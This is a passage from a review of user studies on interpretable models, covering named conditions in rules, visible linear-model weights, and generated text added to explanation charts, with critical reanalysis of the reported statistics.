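Using names slowed participants about as much as adding one to three more compound conditions. All four differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Each participant saw both versions, and the researchers subtracted each person's average time before comparing the versions, so repeated answers from the same person are less of a problem here than in the loan surveys.

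Accuracy did not differ significantly in either experiment. Without names, the odds of a correct answer in Lage and colleagues' data were about 22% lower for medicines (p = 0.09) and 16% lower for recipes (p = 0.22). If 80% of answers were correct with names, a 22% fall in the odds would mean about 76% were correct without them. Names might have prevented a few errors, but Narayanan and colleagues found a tiny difference in the other direction, so there is little reason to believe they did.

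### A mix-up over the two domains

After every question, Lage and colleagues asked participants to rate how hard the explanation was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). They write that people preferred unnamed conditions only in the recipe domain, but their table shows lower difficulty ratings for unnamed conditions in both domains, by 0.23 points for medicines (p = 0.00004) and 0.12 points for recipes (p = 0.017). Correcting for the 66 tests across the paper's three tables puts the significance threshold at about 0.0008, which only the medicine result meets.

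The same reversal occurs in three other places. According to the text, longer explanations significantly slowed people only in the recipe domain, but the table shows this only for medicines. The domains are also reversed in the text's exception to the finding that counterfactual questions take longest, and in its account of which domain gave unclear results for verification questions. A single swap of the column headings would explain all four conflicts, as would a text written from an earlier, mislabelled set of results.

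It is therefore unclear whether the 13-second difference was measured with medicines or with recipes. The main finding doesn't depend on this, because in both cases participants were faster with unnamed conditions and rated them easier. The ratings may not be independent of speed, though. Lage and colleagues point out that participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they may have liked whatever was quick.

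### Why the names didn't help

The definitions caused part of the delay by making the explanations longer. In Lage and colleagues' separate experiment on length, each extra line added about 1.2 seconds for medicines and 1.0 for recipes. Their named versions had three definitions on average, so the extra lines would account for only 3 to 3.5 seconds of the 8- and 13-second delays. In the earlier study, each extra line added more than three seconds, so three definitions would explain most of the delay.

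The rest probably came from having to use the definitions. Narayanan and colleagues describe explanations in which each line defines a concept for the next, so readers had to work through a chain to reach the answer. Every compound condition was also necessary for the answer, so nobody could skip a definition. When the conditions were written out, participants could scan for the words in the observation and often find the answer in one long line. Both teams suggest highlighting those words wherever they appear, which might reduce the extra effort that names require.

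The names could also save little reading. Each compound condition in Lage and colleagues' experiment appeared at most twice in the rules, so a name could shorten the text only if the condition had at least four parts. Every question had a new alien, so learning a definition for one question did not help with the next. A loan officer who applied the same rules all day would soon know what "irregular income" meant and stop looking it up.

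Some of the names were also arbitrary. In one of Narayanan and colleagues' examples, "windy" means that the alien is checking the news or coughing. The letters CIA are a useful group only to someone who already knows the agency, but here the ordinary meaning of "windy" is a distraction. An experiment with program code suggests that the quality of the name matters slightly. In *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021) showed 113 people six mathematical functions, written as one compound expression or split into intermediate steps with meaningful or meaningless names. Steps with meaningful names were significantly better than the compound expression for only one function. For two others, steps with meaningless names seem to have slightly reduced understanding.

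The choice of participants may have hidden a benefit of naming conditions. Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each experiment but dropped anyone who failed to answer a full set of three practice questions correctly, along with a few who took more than five minutes over one question. This removed 59% of the recipe group and 63% of the medicine group. The researchers say many of those people were rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules hard to follow. Names might help such people more than those who can already trace a long condition.

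Participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second, so those who found a version difficult could take longer and still get the answer right. This explains why the effect appeared in time and not in accuracy, but it doesn't explain why participants were slower with names. Lage and colleagues expect that the slower version would produce more errors under a time limit.

### Invented relations in logic programs

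Names are more likely to help in logic programs, because a name can make a program much shorter. Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns logical rules from examples. The rules contain predicates, which are properties or relations such as "is the mother of". Some systems also create their own predicates, which is called predicate invention. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that has to define "grandparent" using only "mother" and "father". The system invents a relation that covers both and gives it the placeholder name "inv", though a person would call it "parent".

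Without the invented relation, defining a great-grandparent takes eight rules with three conditions each, one rule for every combination of mothers and fathers. With it, the definition takes one rule with three conditions, plus two rules with one condition each to define the relation, which cuts the total from 24 conditions to five.

In 2016, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested such programs on 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language (*How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*). The students studied definitions of grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor and answered seven questions about each. Half of the problems used an invented relation for "parent". The rules used "father" and "mother" for some students and "q1" and "q2" for others.

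Familiar words raised average scores on all four problems, but the gain was significant only for grandfather, at an estimated 1.55 questions out of seven (p = 0.03). The gain for great-grandparent was close to significant, at 1.12 (p = 0.07). The students with familiar words also saw an ordinary family tree instead of an abstract one, so they could use what they knew about families throughout. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, a review of research on rules, reports that familiar words did not consistently shorten answer times.

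The invented relation did little by itself. It seemed to help only with great-grandparent, where it saved the most text, and only when students saw "q1" and "q2" and had not been asked to name the program first. That gain of 1.59 questions was not significant (p = 0.09). The relation was always called "p1", never "parent", so the experiment can't show what a compact program with a meaningful name for the relation would have done.

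Students who correctly worked out what a program defined scored higher on its questions. For the program defining ancestor, they averaged 5.75 out of seven, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Having the name may not have caused the better scores, since a student who understands a program can both name it and answer questions about it. Asking students to think of a name before answering had no general benefit. In a pilot study with 16 students who had more experience, about a third made notes on their question sheets, and some wrote in names for the relations before answering. Skilled readers may gain little from printed names because they can supply their own.

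### Recent tests of grouped and named concepts

A newer experiment found that grouping conditions can help even when the group has no name. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught people to classify invented types of flower, mushroom and cactus. Participants saw two examples of each type with explanations, then classified six new cases without explanations. The ordinary explanation of a flower listed its actual habitat, such as water, while a grouped explanation gave "water or mud" because either would satisfy the rule. Other versions left out irrelevant details, or combined grouping with leaving out details.

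People who saw grouped conditions classified new cases more accurately than those who saw the ordinary explanations (p = 0.009), and so did people whose explanations also left out irrelevant details (p = 0.016). Only the explanations that did both made people significantly faster than the ordinary ones. The evidence is fairly thin, because the overall test for accuracy just reached significance (p = 0.049) and three of the four groups had fewer than 20 people. The paper reports 99 participants, but its group sizes add up to 97.

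The grouping also gave participants new information, which may explain the gain. An explanation that mentions only water doesn't indicate that mud would do as well, and participants needed to know this to classify a flower growing in mud. The experiment didn't test a descriptive label such as "wet habitat", so it is unknown whether a name would have improved on the list.

Other recent studies change too much at once to isolate the effect of a name. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested models that first predict named concepts and then use them to reach a decision, with 12 doctors with expertise in skin disease and 104 lay people playing blackjack. Seeing the concepts led people to agree with the model more often but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The comparison group in the blackjack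 study saw no explanation, rather than the same concepts without names.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tested explanations with the names removed, but used a language model as the judge instead of people. Its method explains predictions about patients through recurring patterns, each with a label and a description. With the labels and descriptions removed, these explanations were compared with those from a standard feature-attribution method on how they conveyed concepts. The judge chose the pattern-based explanations in 24 of 50 comparisons and the feature-attribution explanations in 23, with three ties. The labels draw on evidence from many patients, so removing them takes away information as well as names.

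Language models can now produce names easily. Gentili and colleagues used them to suggest meaningful replacements for placeholders like "inv", with promising results on a few hand-written sets of rules. These results don't show whether people understand the renamed rules better. Testing that would require showing readers the same rules with the condition written out, with a placeholder and with the suggested name.

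## Showing the weights inside a model

A linear model is a weighted sum of features, like the invented bank's score, so anyone who knows the weights can calculate every prediction. Many interfaces show only the features and the prediction, which researchers call a black-box display. A clear or white-box display also shows the weights or their effects. Two early studies, from 2018 and 2019, compared these displays. Seeing the weights helped people predict what a simple model would do, but it didn't reliably make them trust or follow the model more, and in several experiments it made the model's mistakes harder to notice.

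The weights are implicit in a black-box display because a reader could work them out from examples. Three exact predictions are usually enough to solve for two weights and a constant, and nine for eight weights and a constant. Few people would attempt this, and rounded predictions give only approximate answers. Printing the weights therefore saves the reader much more work than naming a condition that the rules already spell out.

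### A price worked by hand

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The simpler version used two features:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

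For an apartment with one bathroom and 788 square feet, the model predicts 350,000 + 788,000 − 260,000 = $878,000, or $900,000 after rounding. Participants with the black-box display saw the apartment's features and the $900,000 prediction. Those with the clear display also saw the two weights and the $260,000 deduction.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. A fifth of them had no model, and the rest saw a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. Both models gave the same weights to bathrooms and floor area, and the eight-feature model added six others, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so the groups with a model differed almost entirely in how the model looked.

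Participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

### Two weights help and eight do not

People who saw two weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Based on the published test statistics, showing the weights reduced people's average error by an estimated d = 0.6 when the model had two features, but increased it by about d = 0.2 when it had eight. In a second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, the estimated reduction was about 0.8 and the increase about 0.3.

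Working out a prediction from eight weights takes eight multiplications, and some of the weights were puzzling. The model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight because it overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought this was a mistake. Unexpected signs are common when features are correlated. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) reports that fitted weights swung strongly between positive and negative in two scientific datasets, even though the models predicted well. A reader who treats such a weight as a fact about apartments may be misled.

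People also rarely calculate the full weighted sum. When *Rules or Weights?* asked 24 students to think aloud while using printed weights, some multiplied roughly and ignored the small terms. Others noted only whether each weight was positive or negative and whether the feature's value looked high. In the main experiment, which had 340 participants, those who learned from weights predicted the model's answers about as well with the weights hidden as with them visible. The researchers conclude that weights are easy to internalise, but people who paid little attention to the exact numbers would produce the same result.

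That experiment found no significant difference between three weights and six. Its participants only had to choose between two categories, for which a rough sum is often enough, while those in the apartment task had to give a price. But some people find even a few weights hard to use. In interviews for *Comparables XAI* (2026), which also used house prices, less technical participants struggled to grasp the abstract numbers in a linear model.

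### Understanding the model without following it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the eight-feature black-box model. They found no significant difference in how far people's estimates were from the model's (p = 0.5), and the second experiment gave the same result. People would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

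A third experiment, with 999 people, measured weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.4. Again, weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the black-box eight-feature model (p = 0.2).

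These comparisons changed the number of features and the visibility of the weights together, so they don't isolate the effect of visibility. The appendix reports the effect of visibility alone. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights ended up slightly further from the model's predictions (p = 0.016). In the third, they seem to have relied slightly more on its advice (p = 0.001). Both effects were small (d of about 0.2) and in opposite directions, so showing the weights had no consistent effect on how closely people followed the model.

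Weight of advice can also understate a model's influence. In a pilot study, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction for it, but they had already seen the model's predictions for earlier apartments. People who were shown a model with two visible weights gave first estimates closer to the prediction they had not yet seen. They had probably learned the model's prices per bathroom and per square foot and started using them in their own estimates.

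### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the first experiment tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. The same apartment with one bathroom would come to $816,000, so the model adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that someone in a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs.

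People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not (p = 0.003, d of about 0.2). The effect was larger in the second experiment (d of about 0.3). For the other apartment, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people departed from the prediction. That apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and had sold for $649,000, while the models predicted about $1.1 million and $1.2 million.

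In the third experiment, the effect on the invented apartment disappeared. Participants had estimated all twelve prices before seeing the model, which had already made them consider an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed that the weights had overloaded people with information and made them miss the odd layout. The researchers also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. People with the clear two-feature model could work out its high prediction, and they had that figure in front of them when they gave their own estimate. Those with a black box apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower prediction.

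A fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed that anchor by not asking participants to guess the model's prediction. It used two invented apartments, the one above and another with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half of the participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less (d of about 0.35 for each apartment). With the message, the difference was no longer significant for either apartment (p = 0.996 and p = 0.10).

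This fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it. The paper doesn't directly test whether the message shrank the gap between displays. A rough calculation from its figures suggests that it did for the first apartment (p of about 0.01), but the result for the second is unclear (p of about 0.2). Overload should also be worse with eight weights than with two, yet the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on error detection. Alternatively, the visible sum may have been persuasive. A price of $1.5 million looks less odd beside a calculation that adds up to it, and the message would have weakened that effect too.

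*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives the persuasion account some support. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no sign of accuracy. People who saw the assessments still followed the advice more when the two agreed, but disagreement did not make them more cautious.

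*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested different forms of AI help for people labelling items. When the AI was wrong, showing its evidence and reasoning along with its judgement roughly halved the odds of a correct label, compared with no help. Showing the judgement alone caused no significant drop. The reasoning gave people more chances to find the error but also more grounds for agreeing with the AI.

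The weights did contain a clue to the mistake, since the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this fact to design the trick apartments. Printing the weights made the arithmetic explicit, but participants would still have had to think of the case in which the formula fails. The red message, by contrast, directed people to the relevant fact.

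### An admissions algorithm

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested white-box displays with 199 people and a linear model for graduate admissions. The model sorted applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, using 15 attributes such as test scores and grades. The white-box version had a bar showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. Static versions let people browse a fixed set of applicants, while interactive ones let them change an applicant's attributes and see the decision update. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

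Participants answered twelve comprehension questions, some about how a change would affect an applicant's chances and others about the model's decision. To stop people from relying on common sense, such as the belief that better grades help, the researchers hid the names of three attributes and asked what effect each one had. Participants also rated their understanding and trust from 1 to 7. The averages below come from the paper's regression results.

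| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding | Minutes spent | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all four interfaces improved comprehension over the control, but their results show no significant gain for the static black box. They also report that participants answered about one more question correctly with white-box displays than with black-box ones. In the group averages, the gain is 0.8 for static displays and 0.6 for interactive ones. Their higher estimate seems to come from a comparison that counted the control group as users of the static black box, because the comparison's baseline of 4.88 is about midway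 between those two groups' scores. The true benefit of showing the weights was probably about 0.7 of a question, which is close to the smallest effect this experiment could detect.

Users of the interactive black box scored higher than those who saw the weights on a static display, though they also spent two and a half minutes longer. They could change one attribute at a time to see its effect, and concentrate on what they had not yet understood.

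White-box displays did not significantly raise self-rated understanding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that seeing the model's complexity may have made people less confident even as they learned more. Xuan and colleagues cite a comparison by Bell and colleagues in which people found black-box models just as explainable as a linear regression or a decision tree, possibly because the simpler models showed too much information at once.

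### Why trust did not change

No interface significantly changed trust in the admissions algorithm. But with about 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a half-point change (a d of about 0.4), so it rules out only a large effect.

Participants' comments suggest that explaining how much a test score counts couldn't answer many people's objections. One participant considered the algorithm reliable but was uneasy about a machine making the final decision. Others wanted a person who could recognise exceptional cases, or a chance to argue their own case. Some also disliked that the attribute names were hidden, although this was true for every group.

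In the apartment study, participants compared ten of the model's predictions with real selling prices during practice, whichever display they used. This was a more direct guide to the model's accuracy than its weights, which showed how it reached a figure but added little about how often it was right. Even so, in the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The difference was not significant in the second experiment.

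### Newer experiments

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. Half saw graphs of how each feature, such as temperature or time of day, affected the model's prediction. Everyone learned that the model was off by 80 bikes on average. Among the 180 people who had to choose between the model and their own judgement, 63.9% of those with graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those without (p = 0.72). Average errors were 109 bikes with graphs and 116 without. Neither difference was significant.

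Letting participants adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect than transparency. When they could make adjustments, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect a transparency effect as small as the one they observed. Participants saw the graphs only once, before making any predictions, and the researchers did not check whether participants had studied them.

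Other studies have found changes in trust or confidence. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), users reported more confidence with a white-box assistant than with a black-box one (average ratings of 9.1 and 7.8). They were doing a specialised diagnostic task and could use the explanations to check individual findings, which is harder to do with a general formula.

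The type of explanation may also matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance scores with counterfactual explanations, which describe how the inputs would have to change to produce a different prediction. Compared with no explanation, only counterfactuals that gave a range of values significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and the trust they showed in their behaviour.

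## Adding a written explanation to a chart

Readers who see a chart of weights or feature effects still have to work out what the numbers mean. A paragraph beside the chart can explain them, and language models have made such paragraphs easy to produce. When Truss and colleagues put generated text next to seven charts, people felt they understood the models better and trusted the predictions more. But the researchers asked no factual questions to check this understanding, and the studies that did test comprehension either had mixed results or had no comparison group without the text.

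### What the sentences add

A chart shows information through length, position and colour, so readers have to know what each of these stands for. This is hard with a SHAP beeswarm plot, which has a row for each feature and, in each row, a dot for every case in the dataset. A dot's position shows how far the feature raised or lowered the prediction for that case, its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low, and thick clusters show where many cases lie. Written text can explain what the positions, colours and clusters mean, name the features that matter most, and describe the direction and size of their effects.

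The invented bank's chart is much simpler. It has three bars for the refused applicant: debts −15, years in the job +6 and income −3. The table splits a possible written explanation into sentences and shows how each relates to the chart.

| Sentence | Relation to the chart |
|---|---|
| Each bar shows how far one fact about you moved your score from the average applicant's. | Adds instructions for reading the bars |
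| Your debts mattered most and lowered your score by 15 points. | Restates |
| Your time in your job raised it by 6 points, and your income lowered it by 3. | Restates |
| Together, these facts lowered your score by 12 points. | Restates, since a reader could add up the bars |
| This left you with 43, and we lend to people who score 50 or more. | Adds the score and the threshold |
| You would reach 50 if your debts fell from 35% to 28% of your income. | Adds a way to change the decision |
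| People with large debts are more likely to miss payments. | Adds knowledge about lending |
| The score correctly predicts repayment for nine applicants in ten. | Adds evidence of accuracy |

Only three of the eight sentences restate the chart. The sentence about reaching 50 adds information, because the bars don't show how the score changes with debts. It would be a restatement if the chart were a ceteris-paribus profile, which does show this.

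The eight sentences could also affect people differently. The first might help someone read the next chart as well as this one, while the last might raise trust without helping anyone read a chart. An experiment that adds the whole passage at once measures only the sentences' combined effect.

### Seven charts with and without text

Truss and colleagues took seven charts from published work, covering five explanation methods. The charts concerned job prediction, credit risk, heart attacks, bike rentals, mortality, manufacturing quality and faulty circuit boards. Four explained a single prediction and three described a model's overall behaviour. The researchers gave each chart to GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that accepts images as well as text, with a description of the model behind the chart, its data and its reported performance. They asked for six parts: what the AI is for, what kind of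 chart this is, how to read it, what it shows in this instance, an example or analogy, and what it means in practice.

In August 2026, 128 people recruited through Prolific rated all seven charts with the written explanation and all seven without it. Half saw the version with the text first. For each chart, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model works and that they trusted its prediction.

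| Measure | Chart alone | Chart with text | Estimated gain | Rating rose | No change | Rating fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 | 55.5% | 18.8% | 25.8% |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 | 56.3% | 23.4% | 20.3% |

Both gains were statistically significant (p < 0.001), and a mediation analysis linked most of the gain in trust to the gain in perceived understanding. Dividing the gains by the standard deviation of individual ratings gives a d of about 0.33 for understanding and 0.27 for trust. Truss and colleagues report larger effects, 0.47 and 0.39, because they divide by the standard deviation of participants' changes, which is common for within-subjects experiments. The median participant's average rating rose by 0.14 on both measures, equivalent to rating one of the seven charts one point higher.

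Perceived understanding rose most for the two charts that people had found hardest without text, a heatmap of a circuit board (0.53) and a beeswarm plot (0.41). It rose least for a biography with the important words highlighted (0.19), which people had already found easy. These differences between charts were not statistically significant overall.

People who seldom used explanation tools gained more on both measures than those who used them often. Some of this difference may be because they gave lower ratings to begin with, which left them more room to move up the five-point scale. In contrast, people who frequently used AI in everyday life gained more trust from the text than occasional users. About 59% of the sample said they used explainable-AI tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly high, possibly because some people took the term to include ordinary chatbots.

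The gains were similar in an earlier sample of 63 people, who saw the same charts in October 2025 with text from an older model, GPT-4o. Their perceived understanding rose by 0.43 and their trust by 0.30. The gains also remained when the main sample was limited to the 75 people who passed every attention check (0.38 for perceived understanding and 0.28 for trust).

The evidence on trust is weaker than these figures suggest. Because seeing both versions can affect ratings, Truss and colleagues also compared people on their first seven charts only, when each person had seen just one version. Perceived understanding was still 0.35 points higher with text (p = 0.004), but trust was only 0.09 points higher (p = 0.40). They attribute the trust result to the lower precision of this smaller comparison. But the estimate itself also fell, from 0.26 to 0.09, and a gain of 0.26 would have been significant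 even with the lower precision (p of about 0.02). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.32, so the true gain could still be 0.26.

The text's effect on perceived understanding also depended on the order of viewing. The text made a difference of 0.46 points for people who first saw the charts alone and 0.25 points for those who started with the text. People who read the text first may have remembered some of it when they later saw the charts alone, which would explain the smaller difference.

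### How much of the text people read

The text for the circuit board is about 200 words long, which would take most people around 50 seconds to read. Half of the participants spent less than 15 seconds on that page, including the time to enter their ratings. Many must have skimmed or skipped the text, yet this chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding.

Across all seven charts, the median time per page was 21.4 seconds without text and 22.7 seconds with it. People whose perceived understanding rose more spent, if anything, slightly less extra time on the pages with text. Skimming the text might have been enough to understand the chart. One sentence explains that yellow marks the regions that influenced the model and blue marks those that had little influence, and someone who reads only that can make sense of the heatmap. But a neat explanation under six headings could also make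 a page feel clearer to people who take in very little of it.

In the earlier sample, by contrast, the median time per page almost doubled with text, from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds, so these participants probably read more of it than the later sample did. Truss and colleagues could not explain the difference. But the gains were much the same in both samples, which suggests that careful reading did not produce them.

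The content of the text may also have encouraged trust. The prompt required the language model to end with how the explanation helps real users, to support collaboration between people and AI, and to include any relevant accuracy improvements. The circuit-board text ended by reporting that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%, a result from another study that nobody could learn from the heatmap itself. Three of the seven texts contained performance figures, two favourable and one unfavourable. Excluding the charts for those three texts reduced the gain in trust only slightly, to 0.22, so the figures were not the main cause. However, the remaining texts followed the same prompt, which emphasised practical benefits.

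Researchers can separate the effect of a text's content from the effect of its presence by using a placebo, a passage that looks like an explanation but has no useful content. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Quality Without Usefulness* with forecasts of a household's electricity use. They found that a placebo also raised confidence, and concluded that the presence of text mattered more than its content. Their judges were two language models standing in for non-expert readers, so the result may not apply to people. However, they cite experiments by Shymanski and colleagues in which human users were as satisfied with placebo explanations as with ones they could act on.

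Lukassen and colleagues also found that text did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. In one, the judges chose which of four ranges the forecast's error fell into. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had SHAP values and the model's performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had a written explanation (p = 0.53). Always choosing the most common range would have scored 48%, so the task may have been too hard for any explanation to help. The text didn't significantly raise confidence in this comparison either, so the effect on confidence is not consistent.

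### Studies that tested comprehension

Truss and colleagues could have asked, for example, whether the bike-rental model predicts more or fewer rentals when humidity rises. The chart shows the answer, so comparing scores would have shown whether the text helped people find it. Without such questions, the rise of 0.35 points could mean that people learned more or only felt that they had, as the researchers acknowledge. The statement that people rated was also broader than the charts. A heatmap of one circuit board can show where the model found a fault, but it shows little about how the model works in general.

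An experiment with 280 people compared text and graphical explanations of AI predictions about obesity or reoffending. Participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation (or without one, in the control group), and then picked from a list the features that the AI had used. The explanations were feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals, shown to some participants as coloured bars and to others as bulleted sentences. The researchers scored precision (the share of a person's picks that appeared in the explanation) and recall (the share of the explanation's features that the person picked).

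On the obesity task, people who read text had higher recall than those who saw graphics when the explanation was a feature attribution or a rule, but lower recall when it was a counterfactual. The effect of format on recall differed significantly between explanation types on this task (p < 0.01), but not on the reoffending task. Format made no significant difference to precision on either task. With about 20 people in each group and dozens of statistical tests, the advantage of text for feature attributions is only suggestive. The test also suited text, because someone who had just read a list of feature names could pick them out again without understanding their effects.

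On the obesity task, people who saw bars were more confident in their predictions after seeing the AI's advice than people who read text (p < 0.01), though the two formats produced similar scores on a trust questionnaire. Truss and colleagues did find a gain in trust, but the two results may not conflict, because they added text to a graphic, whereas the obesity experiment replaced the graphic with text. Self-rated understanding did not correlate with precision or recall, which is another reason not to treat the ratings in the seven-chart experiment as a measure of comprehension.

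Text that adds context has had a more rigorous test. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, showed 80 people an explanation of a car-insurance price, in a supervised laboratory session. The explanation listed how each feature, such as the type of car, affected the price. Some versions added three kinds of context:

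- how the pricing model works and how to interpret its explanations
- why insurers use each feature and how it might affect the price
- outside factors, such as the pandemic's influence on the data, or personal details that the insurer collects but the model doesn't use

The added context significantly increased people's satisfaction, but its effect on their measured understanding was not quite significant. Some versions also let people rearrange the features and see how other values would change the price. This increased satisfaction too, but combining it with the added context brought no further improvement. The experiment had only 80 people spread over four versions, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain in understanding. *Contextualising local explanations for non-expert users* (2021), a preliminary online test by the same team, had also found tentative signs of such a gain.

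Bove and colleagues' context corresponds to the sentences about lending in the invented bank's explanation, not the ones that restate the bars. They believe experts in the field should provide the reasons insurers use each feature, rather than developers extracting them from the system or showing examples from the training data. On that view, a developer can't get such text just by giving a language model the chart and asking for a description.

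The highest comprehension scores come from a study that can't show what the text contributed. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application for exploring the inner workings of a language model. The application shows heatmaps of influential words, a three-dimensional map of task types and a diagram of how information passes through the model, and a second language model writes an explanation for each. Eighteen computer science undergraduates used the application and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of its three pages. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%.

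Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the generated text helped novices almost catch up with experts. But every student saw the text, so there are no scores without it to compare with, and the questions may have been easy. The researchers also rely on the lack of a significant correlation between experience and score. The correlation was 0.30, but with only 18 people it had to reach about 0.47 to be significant. Interviews revealed that students also often relied on the person running the session to explain what they were seeing.

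### When the text is wrong

Generated text can misdescribe a chart. For instance, the loan applicant might read that debts raised the score. The text can also accurately describe a chart that misrepresents the model, or a chart of an incorrect prediction. Comparing the text with the chart won't reveal the problem in the last two cases.

To avoid misdescribing the charts, Truss and colleagues had six language models describe all seven, used other language models to grade the descriptions against correct answers, and chose the model with the fewest errors. Two of the researchers also compared the texts with explanations by experts. The team then showed the texts to participants unedited. The paper gives no error rate for the seven final texts, so it is unclear whether any mistakes remained.

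ELIA automatically checks its explanations by splitting each text into separate claims and comparing them with the underlying data. It uses the language model that wrote the text to check the more abstract claims. Across all types of explanation, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed. About one in nine claims failed for the heatmaps, which are the closest to the charts in the other studies.

Passing the check does not make a claim true. One text described the word "of" as connecting "capital" to "France". The checker accepted this because the word's influence score was above a threshold, but the score doesn't show what the word connected. Another text described high activity in the model's last layers as a sign of confidence. The checker accepted this on the general principle that late layers combine information to produce the output, which is not evidence of confidence.

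None of these experiments tested whether people would notice a false description of a chart. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of faulty explanation. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with highlighted time series, the highlighting was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. As it got worse, fewer people learned to predict the AI's answers, but those who did learn still predicted well. Truss and colleagues cite research by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations misled people about how to do a task even when the AI's advice was right. People kept using the faulty reasoning after the AI stopped helping them.

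More studies have looked at explanations of wrong predictions, where persuasive text does harm. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that the more convincing the explanations were that a language model's answer was correct, the worse people became at spotting wrong answers. The explanations people rated most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer were written independently of the process that produced it, so they contained no information about the model's reasoning. People rated the model's own reasoning steps least helpful, with 56.5% of responses calling them helpful. The experiment used answers from a language model rather than charts.

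Lukassen and colleagues found a similar problem with forecasts. They altered some of the inputs to be unlike the model's training data, which made its predictions unreliable. The language models judging the forecasts flagged these predictions less often when they were also given a written explanation. The explanation made the strange inputs seem reasonable instead of pointing out that they were unusual.

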